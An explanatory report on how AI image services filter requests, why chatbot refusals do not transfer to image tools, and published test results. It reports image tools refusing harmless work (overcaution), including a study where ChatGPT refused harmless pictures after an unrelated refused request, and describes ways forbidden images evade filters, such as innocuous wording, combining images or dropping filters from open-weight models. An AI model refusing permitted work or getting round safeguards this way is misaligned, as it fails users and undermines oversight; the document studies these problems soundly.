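# Safeguards in image generators: why they differ from text refusals and from each other, and what permissive image models are misused for

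## How an image request is handled and where it can be stopped

An AI image generator is a program that makes a new picture, or alters an existing one, from a written request. Most people reach one through a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, which has rules about what people may ask for and software filters that enforce them. The generator, rules and filters together make up an image service. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

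Several separate pieces of software handle a single image request, each with access to different information. This helps explain much of the behaviour that can look arbitrary. For example, a chatbot may say that an event never took place while the image tool in the same product generates a convincing photograph of it, and one company's service may refuse a request that another's fulfils.

### From words to a picture

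Most image models use diffusion, autoregressive generation, or a mix of the two.

To build a diffusion model, developers add random noise, like television static, to many captioned pictures and train a neural network to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and runs the network over it repeatedly. Software turns the words of the request into numbers that guide each pass, and the network, having learned which pictures go with which captions, removes noise to form a picture that fits the request. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes how these systems moved from working on the pixels themselves to working on a compressed version of the picture, which takes less computing. Flow matching, a newer related method, learns a continuous path from noise to picture and needs fewer steps.

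An autoregressive model works more like a text chatbot, which writes one fragment of a word after another. It builds a picture out of small coded units, or tokens, and predicts each one from the request and from the tokens already in place. If $c$ is the request and $x_i$ is the $i$-th token, the probability of the whole picture $x$ is

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

where $x_{<i}$ means all the tokens before the $i$-th. A picture takes a lot of them. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, gives 272 tokens for a small square picture at low quality and 4,160 at high quality in the company's earlier GPT Image models.

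Text and images can both be represented as tokens, so one model can hold a conversation and also generate images, which is called native image generation. OpenAI brought it to ChatGPT in March 2025, replacing DALL·E, a separate diffusion model. OpenAI says in *Introducing 4o image generation* that it trained the new model on online images and text together, so that it learned how images relate to one another as well as to language. Google also describes its image models as natively multimodal, for example in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026).

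The two methods overlap a good deal in practice. *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025), a paper on native generation, describes a common design in which an autoregressive model processes the request and passes its result to a diffusion model, which draws the final picture. Even a native system can have a step between the conversation and the drawing. In the 2025 version of ChatGPT, for example, the chat model had to call an image tool. In OpenAI's current developer interface, a developer names a conversational model and an image model separately. The handover from chat to image generation gives the company a place to put filters.

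### Editing a photo

When someone requests a picture using text alone, the model can only reproduce a real person's face from what it learned in training. This works for people who appear in thousands of captioned photographs, but rarely works for someone like a neighbour. Editing removes this limit because the user uploads a photo that supplies the likeness, so the model can depict anyone who has a picture online.

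OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety document for the first native version, lists this kind of transformation as one of the model's new risks. At launch, OpenAI ran a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) on every uploaded image to predict whether it showed a photorealistic adult, a photorealistic child or no photorealistic person. The service refused to edit realistic photos of children, but it would still generate realistic images of children from text descriptions if the requests met its other rules. OpenAI tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children.

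Edits are also harder to filter, because an ordinary holiday photo and an ordinary-sounding instruction can together produce an abusive image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a check for this that analyses the uploaded picture and the instruction together.

### One request, followed through

Suppose a user asks for a photo of a named politician being arrested, when no such arrest has happened. This section uses OpenAI's service as the example because OpenAI has described its safety stack (all its filters and refusals) in a series of system cards. Other companies may apply their safeguards in a different order.

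The chat model receives the request first, along with the whole conversation, including anything the user has written about the purpose of the picture. It can decline to start the image tool, which is a chat-model refusal, or it can reply in text that there was no arrest. OpenAI called the chat model the "first line of defense" in 2025. By September 2026 the company had another language model checking requests against its policy before they reached the image model.

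The next stage is prompt blocking. A filter checks the text that reaches the image tool, along with any uploaded picture, and can stop the process before any image is generated. For the arrest request, the filter can use the politician's name and the situation described, but it can't determine how realistic the image will look or whether it will show the politician bruised and bleeding. OpenAI now uses what it calls a safety reasoning model for this stage. The model takes in both text and images and is trained to reason about the intent of a request and about the content rules.

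If the request gets through, the image model generates the picture, and this step can include safeguards too. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a "thinking" mode that reasons before it draws. OpenAI trained this mode to answer a harmful request with a harmless picture, an approach the company calls safe completion. The model might draw the arrest as an obvious cartoon, for example, or show an invented person in handcuffs. In OpenAI's tests, the faster standard mode more often produced the requested picture, so it relied more on the filters around it.

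The next stage is output blocking, in which the safety reasoning model inspects the finished picture and withholds it if it breaks the rules. This is the first point at which software can judge how photographic the result looks, whose face it shows and how violent it is. The check can catch a bad picture that came from an innocent prompt. OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 found that the prompt check and the picture check each caught violations that the other missed, which is a good reason to run both. But the picture alone can't establish whether the politician was ever arrested, so a filter meant to block false scenes has to get that fact from somewhere else.

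Child sexual abuse material has its own checks. In the 2025 version, OpenAI used a tool from the child-protection organisation Thorn to compare every upload with known abuse images. OpenAI rejected and reported confirmed matches and banned the accounts. A second program checked both uploads and generated pictures for abuse images that nobody had catalogued yet.

If the arrest picture passes every check, the service adds a provenance mark, a record that the image came from an AI. There are two main kinds, and OpenAI now uses both. C2PA metadata is a signed statement of origin attached to the image file, in a format that many companies share. It is easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy it and some websites remove it. SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed, is an invisible watermark in the image itself, so it remains when the metadata is gone. Google also combines the two, according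 to *Nano Banana 2*, its announcement of one of its image models.

A provenance mark doesn't stop the user from receiving the picture, and it helps only later viewers who think to check for it. PetaPixel's *Google Rolls Out Pro AI Image Features for Everyone* (2026) reports Google's figure of more than 20 million uses of the SynthID checker in the Gemini app in the few months after the checker launched in November 2025. That is a small number compared with billions of images a week.

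The last stage is account review, in which automated systems and human reviewers can look back at a pattern of use that the earlier filters can't detect from a single request. Forty arrest pictures made in the week before an election are harder to explain as a joke between friends than one is. The company can suspend the account, but by then the pictures are already out. OpenAI gives details of this process only for biological weapons risks, where it combines reasoning models with human reviewers. For other kinds of misuse, it mentions broader "offline monitoring" without explaining how it works, so it is hard to tell how closely anyone would review the arrest picture.

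### How a text chatbot differs

In a text chatbot, the same trained model usually writes both answers and refusals. Whether it answers, corrects the user or declines depends on how the developer trained it. It can also answer part of a question, or repeat a false claim and then rebut it. Developers therefore test refusal as a property of the model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card for two text models, puts safe completions under the heading of model safety.

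Text services have filters too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a combination of trained behaviour, separate blocking safeguards and monitoring. The Images 2.0 card compares its biological-risk filter for pictures with a live filter that already ran on text. But an image service relies more on components outside the model that produces the output, and a well-behaved chat model is only one of those components.

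### Controls built in before release

Some safeguards are in place before a user enters a prompt. Developers can filter the training data, on the theory that a model can't easily reproduce what it wasn't trained on. For Images 2.5, OpenAI reduced personal information in the data and used classifiers to exclude or reduce harmful material, including sexual content involving minors.

Developers can also try to remove a concept that a model has already learned. They retrain it slightly so that a particular name or phrase no longer leads the model to draw what it refers to. The model might then respond to a celebrity's name by drawing a generic person.

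Both methods suit content that nobody should be making, but they are a poor fit for the arrest picture. An image model can combine things it has learned separately, so it can show this politician in handcuffs after training only on photographs of the politician and photographs of other people's arrests. A useful model will have seen plenty of each. To make the combination impossible, the developer would have to remove either the politician or arrests from what the model can draw, which would also prevent every legitimate picture that depends on the removed subject. If the politician's face is removed, a user can still supply it by uploading a photo.

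### The app, the developer interface and the download

The same image model can behave differently depending on how a person reaches it. In the ChatGPT app, a request passes through the chat model. OpenAI's guide describes two interfaces for developers. One works through a conversational model, much as the app does. The other sends the prompt directly to the image model, so there is no chat model to refuse it, although the filters still apply. Developers can also make the filters less restrictive by changing a moderation setting from its default level to "low", according to OpenAI's reference pages.

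The developer interface can seem stricter than ChatGPT to the people using it. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that the interface, at its "low" setting, blocked requests that ChatGPT always fulfilled. This is a single complaint, and the cause is unclear. A chat model can reword a request before passing it on, which might explain the difference.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The filters described above are mostly separate programs that the person running the model can leave out, and there is no company account to suspend. Only the controls inside the model itself come with the download, and further training can undo those. A company can withdraw a model that it hosts, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 in May 2026 and its first GPT Image model that October, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands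 of people have already copied.

### What a model can draw, what the rules allow, what the filters catch

OpenAI's treatment of public figures shows how these three things differ. The company tried to stop DALL·E from producing any picture of a public figure. The 2025 model could draw many public figures from a name alone, and OpenAI decided not to block images of adult public figures, while letting public figures opt out and keeping its bans on violent, hateful and erotic images. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written by OpenAI's head of model behaviour the week of the launch, describes this choice about rules as a move away from "blanket refusals" towards preventing real-world harm. In the same release, the model could also imitate some living artists' styles, but OpenAI added a refusal for those requests.

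These rules allow a picture of a politician giving a speech, but the arrest picture is a borderline case. The 2026 system cards state that deepfakes, including political images of real people and events, break OpenAI's usage policies, and a realistic photo of an arrest that never happened probably counts as a deepfake.

Whether the service then stops the picture depends on its filters, which err in both directions. They let through some images that the rules forbid and block some that the rules permit, which is called over-refusal. Users can't easily tell an error from a correct decision. If a service delivers the arrest picture, its rules may allow such pictures, or a filter may have missed one. If it refuses, the filter may have applied the rule correctly or blocked a permitted picture. OpenAI's error messages can give developers a partial explanation by naming the stage that blocked an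 image and a broad category such as violence or harassment. OpenAI's guide advises developers to keep the message to their own users generic, so the person who typed the request may learn only that it didn't go through.

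## Why a refusal in text does not carry over to images

Many US states let voters return postal ballots through a locked public drop box. A recurring false claim is that fraudsters stuff these boxes with fake ballots. If a user asks a chatbot whether this decided an election, the chatbot can say that it didn't and describe the checks that would have caught fake ballots.

Now suppose the user asks the same product for a photo of a person putting a stack of envelopes in a drop box. The request contains no false claim for the chatbot to rebut. It names no real person, and the finished picture contains no nudity, blood or children, so the filters are unlikely to block it. The user then has a picture that looks like evidence for the claim the chatbot just rejected.

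In 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, found that six chatbots all declined to endorse false election claims, while image tools produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The centre repeated its image tests in October and found that only one company had made real safety improvements (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*).

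There are several reasons for the split, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Separate components make the decisions

A chat model mostly learns to refuse from examples of written requests and good replies. A prompt filter learns from requests that people or other models have labelled as acceptable or not, and an output filter learns from labelled pictures. Training the chat model to reject the drop-box claim therefore doesn't change either filter.

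*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares the safety of text and image outputs from models that handle both. The researchers gave the models 6,802 risky requests across seven kinds of task. To write the requests, they chose a concrete element that would break the rules, built a plausible scene around it and adapted the scene to each task. Three AI models judged the results, and their average scores closely matched those of human raters. GPT-5 produced harmful output for 6.2% of text-to-text requests and 26.4% of text-to-image requests. For Gemini 2.5, the figures were 36.4% and 44.0%.

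GPT-5 itself wrote most of its refusals on text tasks, but on image tasks every refusal from both companies' products came from the system around the model. That system returned an error or nothing at all, and the models' own training to refuse played no visible part.

The text and image results aren't directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues used different scenes for the two kinds of task. Harmful output may have been easier to get with the image scenes. Their results for open-weight models offer a rough check, since those models answer whether or not a request is safe. Of the ten that did both tasks, eight had harmful-output rates about 10 to 17 percentage points higher for images. Gemini's gap of 8 points is smaller, so the choice of scenes could explain all of it. GPT-5's gap of 20 points is harder to attribute to the scenes, because its rate quadrupled between text and images,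 while the rates of those eight open-weight models rose by between a fifth and just over a third.

A product sometimes refuses harmless image requests while still fulfilling text requests. DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, ran 40 conversations by hand in ChatGPT in November 2025. Thirty began with a request to remove a watermark from a copyrighted photo, which ChatGPT correctly refused. In those conversations it then refused 116 of 120 requests for harmless pictures, such as a coffee cup on a table, but wrote a short computer program every time it was asked. It refused nothing in the ten conversations without the watermark request.

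In 13 of the 30 blocked conversations, the chat model's replies attributed the block to earlier requests. One reply stated that "there's nothing inherently wrong with your request." These conversations all took place with one product on one day, and DeVilling doesn't claim to know the cause. But it seems unlikely that the same component blocked a picture of a kitchen and wrote that the request was fine.

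### Safety training transfers poorly without help

In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) tested whether native image generation, in which one model produces both the words and the picture, solves this problem. They used Janus-Pro, a small open-weight model of this kind, with pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. They first trained the model to associate feet with an obscure phrase. Then, using text alone, they trained it to refuse requests for feet under the usual names, including deliberate misspellings.

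The model refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word and 24% of those that used the obscure phrase. It could draw feet as well as before. The training had taught it to refuse certain words but did little to stop it from drawing what those words described.

The researchers planted the obscure phrase themselves, and the refusal rates varied a lot between their three training runs. A large commercial model with broader refusal training might do better. But the same paper has evidence of a more basic weakness. GPT-5 got about 6% of the checked details wrong when it redrew famous film posters from memory in ChatGPT, and 45% wrong when it described the same posters in words. The researchers also trained Janus-Pro and a second model to draw 600 invented people from their names. Both models drew the right hair and eyes, but their written answers about the same faces were barely better than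 guesses. If a model can draw things it can't describe, teaching it to refuse descriptions is an unreliable way to control what it draws.

Models can also refuse unsafe requests less often when the request includes an image. *MMAligner* (2026) compared unsafe requests in text alone with equivalent requests that included an image. Across four open-weight models, adding the image lowered the refusal rate by an average of 31.61%, and two of the models then refused fewer than 5% of the requests. The models were responding in text, so the result is about how they interpret images and has no direct bearing on image generation.

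There is also evidence that safety training can carry over from text to images if developers work at it. Researchers can often find a "refusal direction" in a language model, a pattern of internal activity that, when strengthened, makes the model more likely to refuse. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that directions taken from text also work on images and video that users supply. The effect varied between models, and using the directions also made models refuse safe inputs until the researchers corrected for differences in how the models represent text and images.

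*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) took similar directions from language models and applied them to separate image generators, including Qwen-Image and two versions of Flux. This reduced harmful output, but stronger corrections made the images match their prompts less closely, and one model lost quality much faster than the others. So some of what a model learns about safety from text is useful for images, but a developer has to transfer it deliberately.

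### A picture can't include its own rebuttal

A chatbot has many options between answering and refusing, such as explaining why people believe a claim, or answering the part that has a true answer and correcting the rest. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center describes chatbots that praised users' patriotism and sympathised with their suspicions, but still gave them facts that contradicted a conspiracy theory (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*).

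The chat model can do something similar for the drop-box photo by writing underneath that the scene is imaginary. But that sentence stays in the chat when a user saves the picture and posts it elsewhere. Text has a version of this problem, because anyone can quote half of a chatbot's reply, and a fake news report is as easy to copy as a fake photo. Still, someone has to cut the correction out of a written answer, while saving an image file leaves it behind automatically.

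Style is the closest a picture can come to a qualified answer. *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete* (Pearl, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would draw scenes of election interference as cartoons, to make viewers less likely to mistake an imagined scene "for documentary evidence". A cartoon style covers the whole picture, so it survives a screenshot or crop that might remove a caption or corner watermark. But it is a crude qualification, because many cartoons depict real events, and viewers who can tell that a scene was drawn may still not know whether it happened.

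### Harmless words can describe a damaging picture

A text filter can catch an accusation if the request states it. In 2024, ChatGPT refused to draw ballot drop-box stuffing because the image might seem to promote or depict election fraud (Michigan Public, 2024). But a request for a person with a stack of envelopes describes much the same picture without accusing anyone.

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much image-editing services depend on wording. The researchers paired each of 660 pictures, half of them harmful, with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, three asked for a safer version of the picture, and three had an openly harmful purpose. The researchers ran all 5,940 pairs through several systems, including older image models from Google and OpenAI.

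| Request | Google: blocked | OpenAI: blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, any picture | 87.1% | 81.6% |
| Neutral instruction, harmful picture | 24.2% | 22.4% |

When the instruction was harmful, refusal rates for harmful and harmless pictures differed by less than half a percentage point. OpenAI's system refused one harmful instruction every time and another only about two-thirds of the time, although an automated moderation tool had given both the same risk score. Yang and colleagues suspect that a single word triggered the stricter treatment.

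The second row of the table may include reasonable edits, such as brightening a violent news photo, so it isn't simply a failure rate. Yang and colleagues accept that the right response is debatable. They also found that the systems could judge some pictures from the image itself. In the sexual category, OpenAI's system allowed 60.4% of edits to safe pictures and 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. For hateful content, it allowed 65.9% of edits to safe pictures and 68.1% of edits to unsafe ones, so it showed no sign of distinguishing them. The researchers point out that developers have used nudity detectors for more than a decade. With similar effort, filters for other subjects might depend less on wording.

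The drop-box photo is harder than any of these because the harm isn't visible in it. The person could be committing fraud, or could be returning ballots for the whole family, which some states allow. The envelopes might even be ordinary letters.

Harmless images can also be combined into a harmful one. Lee and colleagues tested requests to do this, and GPT-5 produced harmful output for 34.8% of them, compared with 26.4% when the request was text alone.

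### Image rules mostly list subjects

Yang and colleagues also compared the usage rules of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba across 11 risk categories. All three companies ban hateful, violent and sexual content. Political content gets the least attention, and in the researchers' reading, only OpenAI's rules address it.

All three also ban deception, but the definition that the researchers use, from a 2022 OpenAI policy, is based on subject rather than truth. It covers major conspiracies and events related to major ongoing geopolitical events. The same policy's definition of political content mentions ballot boxes. A filter that applied that definition literally would block the drop-box photo whether the user wanted to fake a crime or show first-time voters where to put their ballots.

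It makes sense for companies to write rules this way, because software can recognise a subject but can't determine whether the event shown took place, as with the arrest picture. An uncaptioned photo of a stranger at a drop box becomes part of a false claim only when someone posts it with a place and a date, and the image service never sees that post.

Rules for chatbots also list subjects, and the same document often covers both text and images. But developers separately train chatbots to give accurate answers, which is probably why a chatbot corrects the drop-box claim even if no rule mentions elections. An image model learns to produce a picture that fits the request, and a picture can do that even if it shows something that never happened.

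In the Brennan Center's tests, xAI's chatbot Grok replied at one point that election disinformation "isn't listed in disallowed activities", according to Ahmed. Some of OpenAI's rules come closer to addressing truth, including its ban on political deepfakes of real people and events. Such rules are easiest to apply when a request names someone or something that a filter can look up, which the drop-box request doesn't do.

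### The model adds details that nobody requested

The prompt "A person putting a stack of envelopes in a drop box" leaves out most of the picture's details. The model generates the rest, including the person's age and skin colour, whether it is night, whether the person is glancing over one shoulder and what the sign on the box says. Any of these details could make the picture more damaging, and a prompt filter can't check them because it runs before the image is generated.

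Most of the evidence for this is anecdotal. Norden told Hendrix that image tools often added government seals and real officials that the testers hadn't asked for, which made the fakes more convincing. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, reported that when users asked the two services to restore a photo without attaching one, both made up a picture, often a disturbing one.

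Newer models may add better details. The thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search the web while it plans a picture, which OpenAI presents as a way to turn a basic prompt into a well-researched image. That's useful for a museum poster, but it might also give the drop-box photo the right style of box for a particular county.

Chatbots invent details too, of course. For images, the problem is mainly one of timing, and output blocking can deal with much of it.

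### Where the image tool is stricter

Image generators may also refuse subjects that chatbots will discuss. While OpenAI was trying to stop DALL·E from drawing public figures, ChatGPT could discuss them at length. A chatbot can explain the history of the swastika to a student writing an essay, but an image generator may refuse to illustrate the essay because of a rule against hateful symbols.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of the stereotypes that image models draw by default, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests and 44.0% of prompts about race. One prompt that failed on all three attempts was "Bangladesh's social environment toward women", which contains no slur or violence. In the interactive version, the model sometimes responded to prompts about race and religion with text instead of a picture. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned nothing for only 0.3% of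 requests, so an image service can run without refusing as often as Nano Banana 2 does. But *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, records a lapse by GPT Image 2, which refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital.

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the largest academic test of over-refusal in image models, contains 4,600 harmless requests in nine sensitive categories and 1,785 harmful ones for comparison. For most categories, the researchers took harmless questions that text chatbots tend to refuse by mistake and had an AI model turn them into image requests. They deliberately kept the harmless requests that another model was inclined to refuse, so the refusal rates below are much higher than an ordinary user would see.

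| System | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| DALL·E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| DALL·E 3, in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |

Newer models have since replaced these, but the two DALL·E 3 rows show that the same image model refused nearly three times as many harmless requests inside ChatGPT as through the developer interface. When harmless requests touched on individuals' privacy, it refused 88.0% in ChatGPT and 7.5% through the developer interface. Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT applied stricter filters because it serves the general public.

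The systems that handled harmful requests more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones. In the category of illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro and the ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3 even refused more of the harmless requests than of the harmful ones.

Photo-editing safeguards also block harmless requests. The Google and OpenAI systems that Yang and colleagues tested blocked 14.0% and 11.5% of harmless edits, though they blocked just 3.6% and 0.7% on a separate set of everyday photos. Both systems also refused about a fifth of requests to make a harmful picture safer, for example by blurring the disturbing part.

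### Whether one model that checks everything would close the gap

One objection is that these problems are temporary. A single reasoning model could apply one policy to the conversation, any uploaded photo and the finished picture. OpenAI's safety reasoning model is a step in that direction.

Much of the objection is right. A single checker with access to the whole request would have no reason to block a coffee cup because of an earlier watermark, and it could catch a government seal that the user never requested. Reasoning before drawing also seems to help. On prompts that OpenAI designed to produce forbidden pictures, the thinking mode of Images 2.0 drew one 6.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the standard mode. The models that Lee and colleagues tested were weaker judges, and many of their verdicts on whether their own output was harmful matched those of outside judges only about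 60% of the time. But those models date from 2025 or earlier, and a checker trained for the job should do better.

Better checking helps less with the drop-box photo, because even an excellent checker would find only an ordinary person, some envelopes and a box. The conversation might contain a clue, such as an hour of complaints about a stolen election, but many requests come with no context. The checker would still need a rule for realistic pictures of things that could have happened but didn't. If it let the picture through, any correction would stay in the chat when the picture was shared elsewhere.

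The company then has to allow such pictures, refuse them or change their style. Each option disadvantages someone. OpenAI's use of a cartoon style makes a fake less convincing, but if the filter is too broad, a county election office that wants a realistic picture for its voter guide of someone returning a ballot may also get a cartoon.

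## What developers' own tests show

Before releasing an image service, a developer can send it thousands of requests for forbidden pictures and count how many it delivers. The developer can also count how many harmless requests the service refuses. OpenAI has published results like these for several versions of ChatGPT's image tool. Other developers have mostly described their tests and published few numbers.

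### The cost of refusing more

In March 2025, OpenAI tested the first native version of the tool with prompts from three sources. The first was red teaming, in which outside testers tried to get the service to produce forbidden pictures. OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. The second was thousands of artificial conversations that the company generated from its content rules, and the third was text prompts that imitated real use.

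OpenAI ran each set with the filters alone, meaning prompt blocking and output blocking, and then with chat-model refusals added.

| Source of prompts | Unsafe results: filters alone | Unsafe results: with chat refusals | Over-refusal: filters alone | Over-refusal: with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
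| Imitations of real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals removed about a third of the unsafe results and more than doubled over-refusal. On the prompts that imitated real use, they changed each rate by only 0.3 percentage points. This is probably because testers look for the edge of the rules, so even their harmless requests tend to be close to it, while an ordinary request, such as one for a birthday card, gives the chat model little reason to refuse.

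Most of the extra over-refusal came from requests for violent, abusive and hateful pictures. For these, chat refusals cut unsafe results on the human testers' prompts from 8.6% to 4.8%, but raised over-refusal from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic pictures, unsafe results fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and over-refusal rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. This difference fits OpenAI's rules at the time, which generally allowed violence in fiction and hateful symbols in critical or educational pictures. The chat model therefore had to infer what a picture was for, which is seldom necessary with a request for pornography.

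In the last row of the table, prompts that imitated ordinary use surprisingly led to unsafe results more often than prompts from people who were trying to cause them. OpenAI doesn't explain why. It chose the examples from its safety categories, so the 7% figure is almost certainly not the share of all ChatGPT images that broke the rules. The set probably contained many borderline requests that were harder to catch than testers' more blatant ones. It also contained only text, so it doesn't show how the service handled real people's edits of uploaded photos.

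### Two filters that miss some of the same pictures

A year later, OpenAI measured the filters separately. In April 2026, it tested Images 2.0 with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and let the model draw them. An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 pictures broke the rules. OpenAI then checked whether each filter would have stopped them.

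The output filter caught 598 of the 685. The prompt filter caught 529. Together they caught 658, a recall of 96.1%, and missed 27.

It is tempting to treat two filters like two locks on a door and multiply their failure rates. The output filter missed 87 pictures and the prompt filter missed 156. If the two failed independently, the number that got past both would be about

$$685 \times \frac{87}{685} \times \frac{156}{685} \approx 20$$

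The actual number was 27, so the failures overlap. The prompt filter caught 78% of the requests whose pictures the output filter also caught, but only 69% of those whose pictures the output filter missed.

The overlap is small, and seven extra pictures is close to what chance alone could produce. The filters also needn't share a specific flaw. If both are good at catching nudity but worse at recognising instructions for a crime, pooling the two subjects would produce extra overlap even if the filters failed independently within each subject. Either way, adding another filter of the same kind would probably help less than multiplying the percentages suggests.

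The results for the thinking mode are a good example of how recall can mislead. OpenAI ran the same prompts more than twice on average, because the first run produced too few forbidden pictures to measure the filters well. Here are the two modes side by side:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures made | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the output filter | 598 | 357 |
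| Caught by the prompt filter | 529 | 222 |
| Caught by at least one filter | 658 | 406 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The filters caught a smaller share of the forbidden pictures from the thinking mode, 87.5% compared with 96.1%. But this mode produced far fewer forbidden pictures, so they would have reached users at almost the same rate. The thinking mode's safe completions probably worked best on blatant requests, which would leave the filters with the subtle cases. The prompt filter caught fewer than half of them.

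If the failures had been independent, about 56 of the thinking mode's pictures would have got through. The actual number was 58, so the overlap almost disappears. However, these pictures came from repeated runs of the same prompts, so a few difficult prompts may account for many of the misses.

### Blocked or replaced with something harmless

In September 2026, OpenAI reported results for the two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare. It again used hostile prompts and sorted the results into harmless pictures, blocks and forbidden pictures shown to the user. Users were shown a forbidden picture for 1.09% of the prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with the older Images 2.0.

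Sunburst's rate of letting forbidden pictures through is a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but the difference isn't statistically significant. OpenAI gave both models the same prompts and used a test that considers only the prompts on which their results differed, and there were too few of these to rule out chance. The rise in harmless pictures, from 75.2% to 77.0%, was significant. So there is decent evidence that the newer model produced acceptable pictures more often, but weaker evidence that it let fewer forbidden ones through.

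In April, fewer than 0.9% of the Images 2.0 pictures were forbidden and got past both filters. In September, OpenAI reported 1.64% for the same product. The company doesn't explain the change, but different prompts or stricter grading could have caused it, so the two results don't establish a trend. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which collects its system cards, lists a newer card for Images 2.6, so the September results describe an earlier version.

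The results for Sunburst vary a lot by subject:

| Subject of the prompt | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
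| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |

Most sexual prompts ended in a block, while most political ones produced a harmless picture. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but the requests themselves suggest several possible reasons.

A model can often make a political request acceptable by changing part of the picture. If a user asks for a senator taking a bribe, the model can draw the senator at a desk, or draw the bribe as a cartoon. With a sexual request, the forbidden content is usually the whole purpose of the picture. The model could put clothes on everyone, but the result might still be suggestive enough to break the rules.

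The two kinds of request may also fail at different stages. Sexual requests often contain words that a prompt filter can recognise, and if the filter blocks a request before it reaches the image model, the model can't draw a harmless substitute. Political requests can consist entirely of ordinary words, as the drop-box request does, so they are more likely to reach the model, which then draws something.

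The rules probably matter too, since OpenAI allows many pictures of politicians and few sexual ones. The test counts a picture as "harmless" if the grader found no violation, whether or not the model made it safer than what was requested. The 90.4% may therefore include pictures that closely match the request and that the rules allow. The published figures don't separate these from pictures the model made safer.

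The sexual category is the exception, since at least 72.9% of prompts in every other category produced a harmless picture. Images 2.0 had the same split, with harmless pictures for 10.4% of sexual prompts and 89.4% of political ones. Other companies' models may have a different balance. For example, *A Safety Report* describes Google's Nano Banana Pro as altering risky requests to draw safer pictures, while Seedream 4.5 tends either to block a request or to let it through.

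Among the named subjects, wrongdoing had the highest rate of forbidden pictures shown, even though few wrongdoing prompts ended in a block. If the blocks and the forbidden pictures shown were all the cases that needed stopping, the filters stopped 78% of them for wrongdoing and 99.4% for sexual content. The difference may be because nudity is visible in the picture, while whether a diagram helps someone commit a crime depends on what it explains and whether the explanation is correct.

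OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts per subject, but the percentages suggest that many of these rates depend on only a few pictures. Every percentage for extremism, across all three models, fits a set of 39 prompts. If that was the set's size, the improvement from 2.56% to 0.00% would be a difference of one picture. The political percentages fit a set of 282 prompts, with Sunburst showing one forbidden picture and Images 2.0 showing three. Larger sets could produce the same percentages, but small ones would help explain why none of the differences in forbidden pictures shown was significant.

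OpenAI counts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in the "Other" category, not in the political row. That category also includes religious satire, attempts to get around the safeguards and several other things, so the rate for fabricated scenes of real people could be much higher or lower than the category's 1.64%.

### Why most blocks could be mistakes

All the 2026 figures above come from prompts that OpenAI wrote to challenge its safeguards. Most requests in ordinary use are harmless, so a blocked request is more likely to be a harmless one than it is in these tests.

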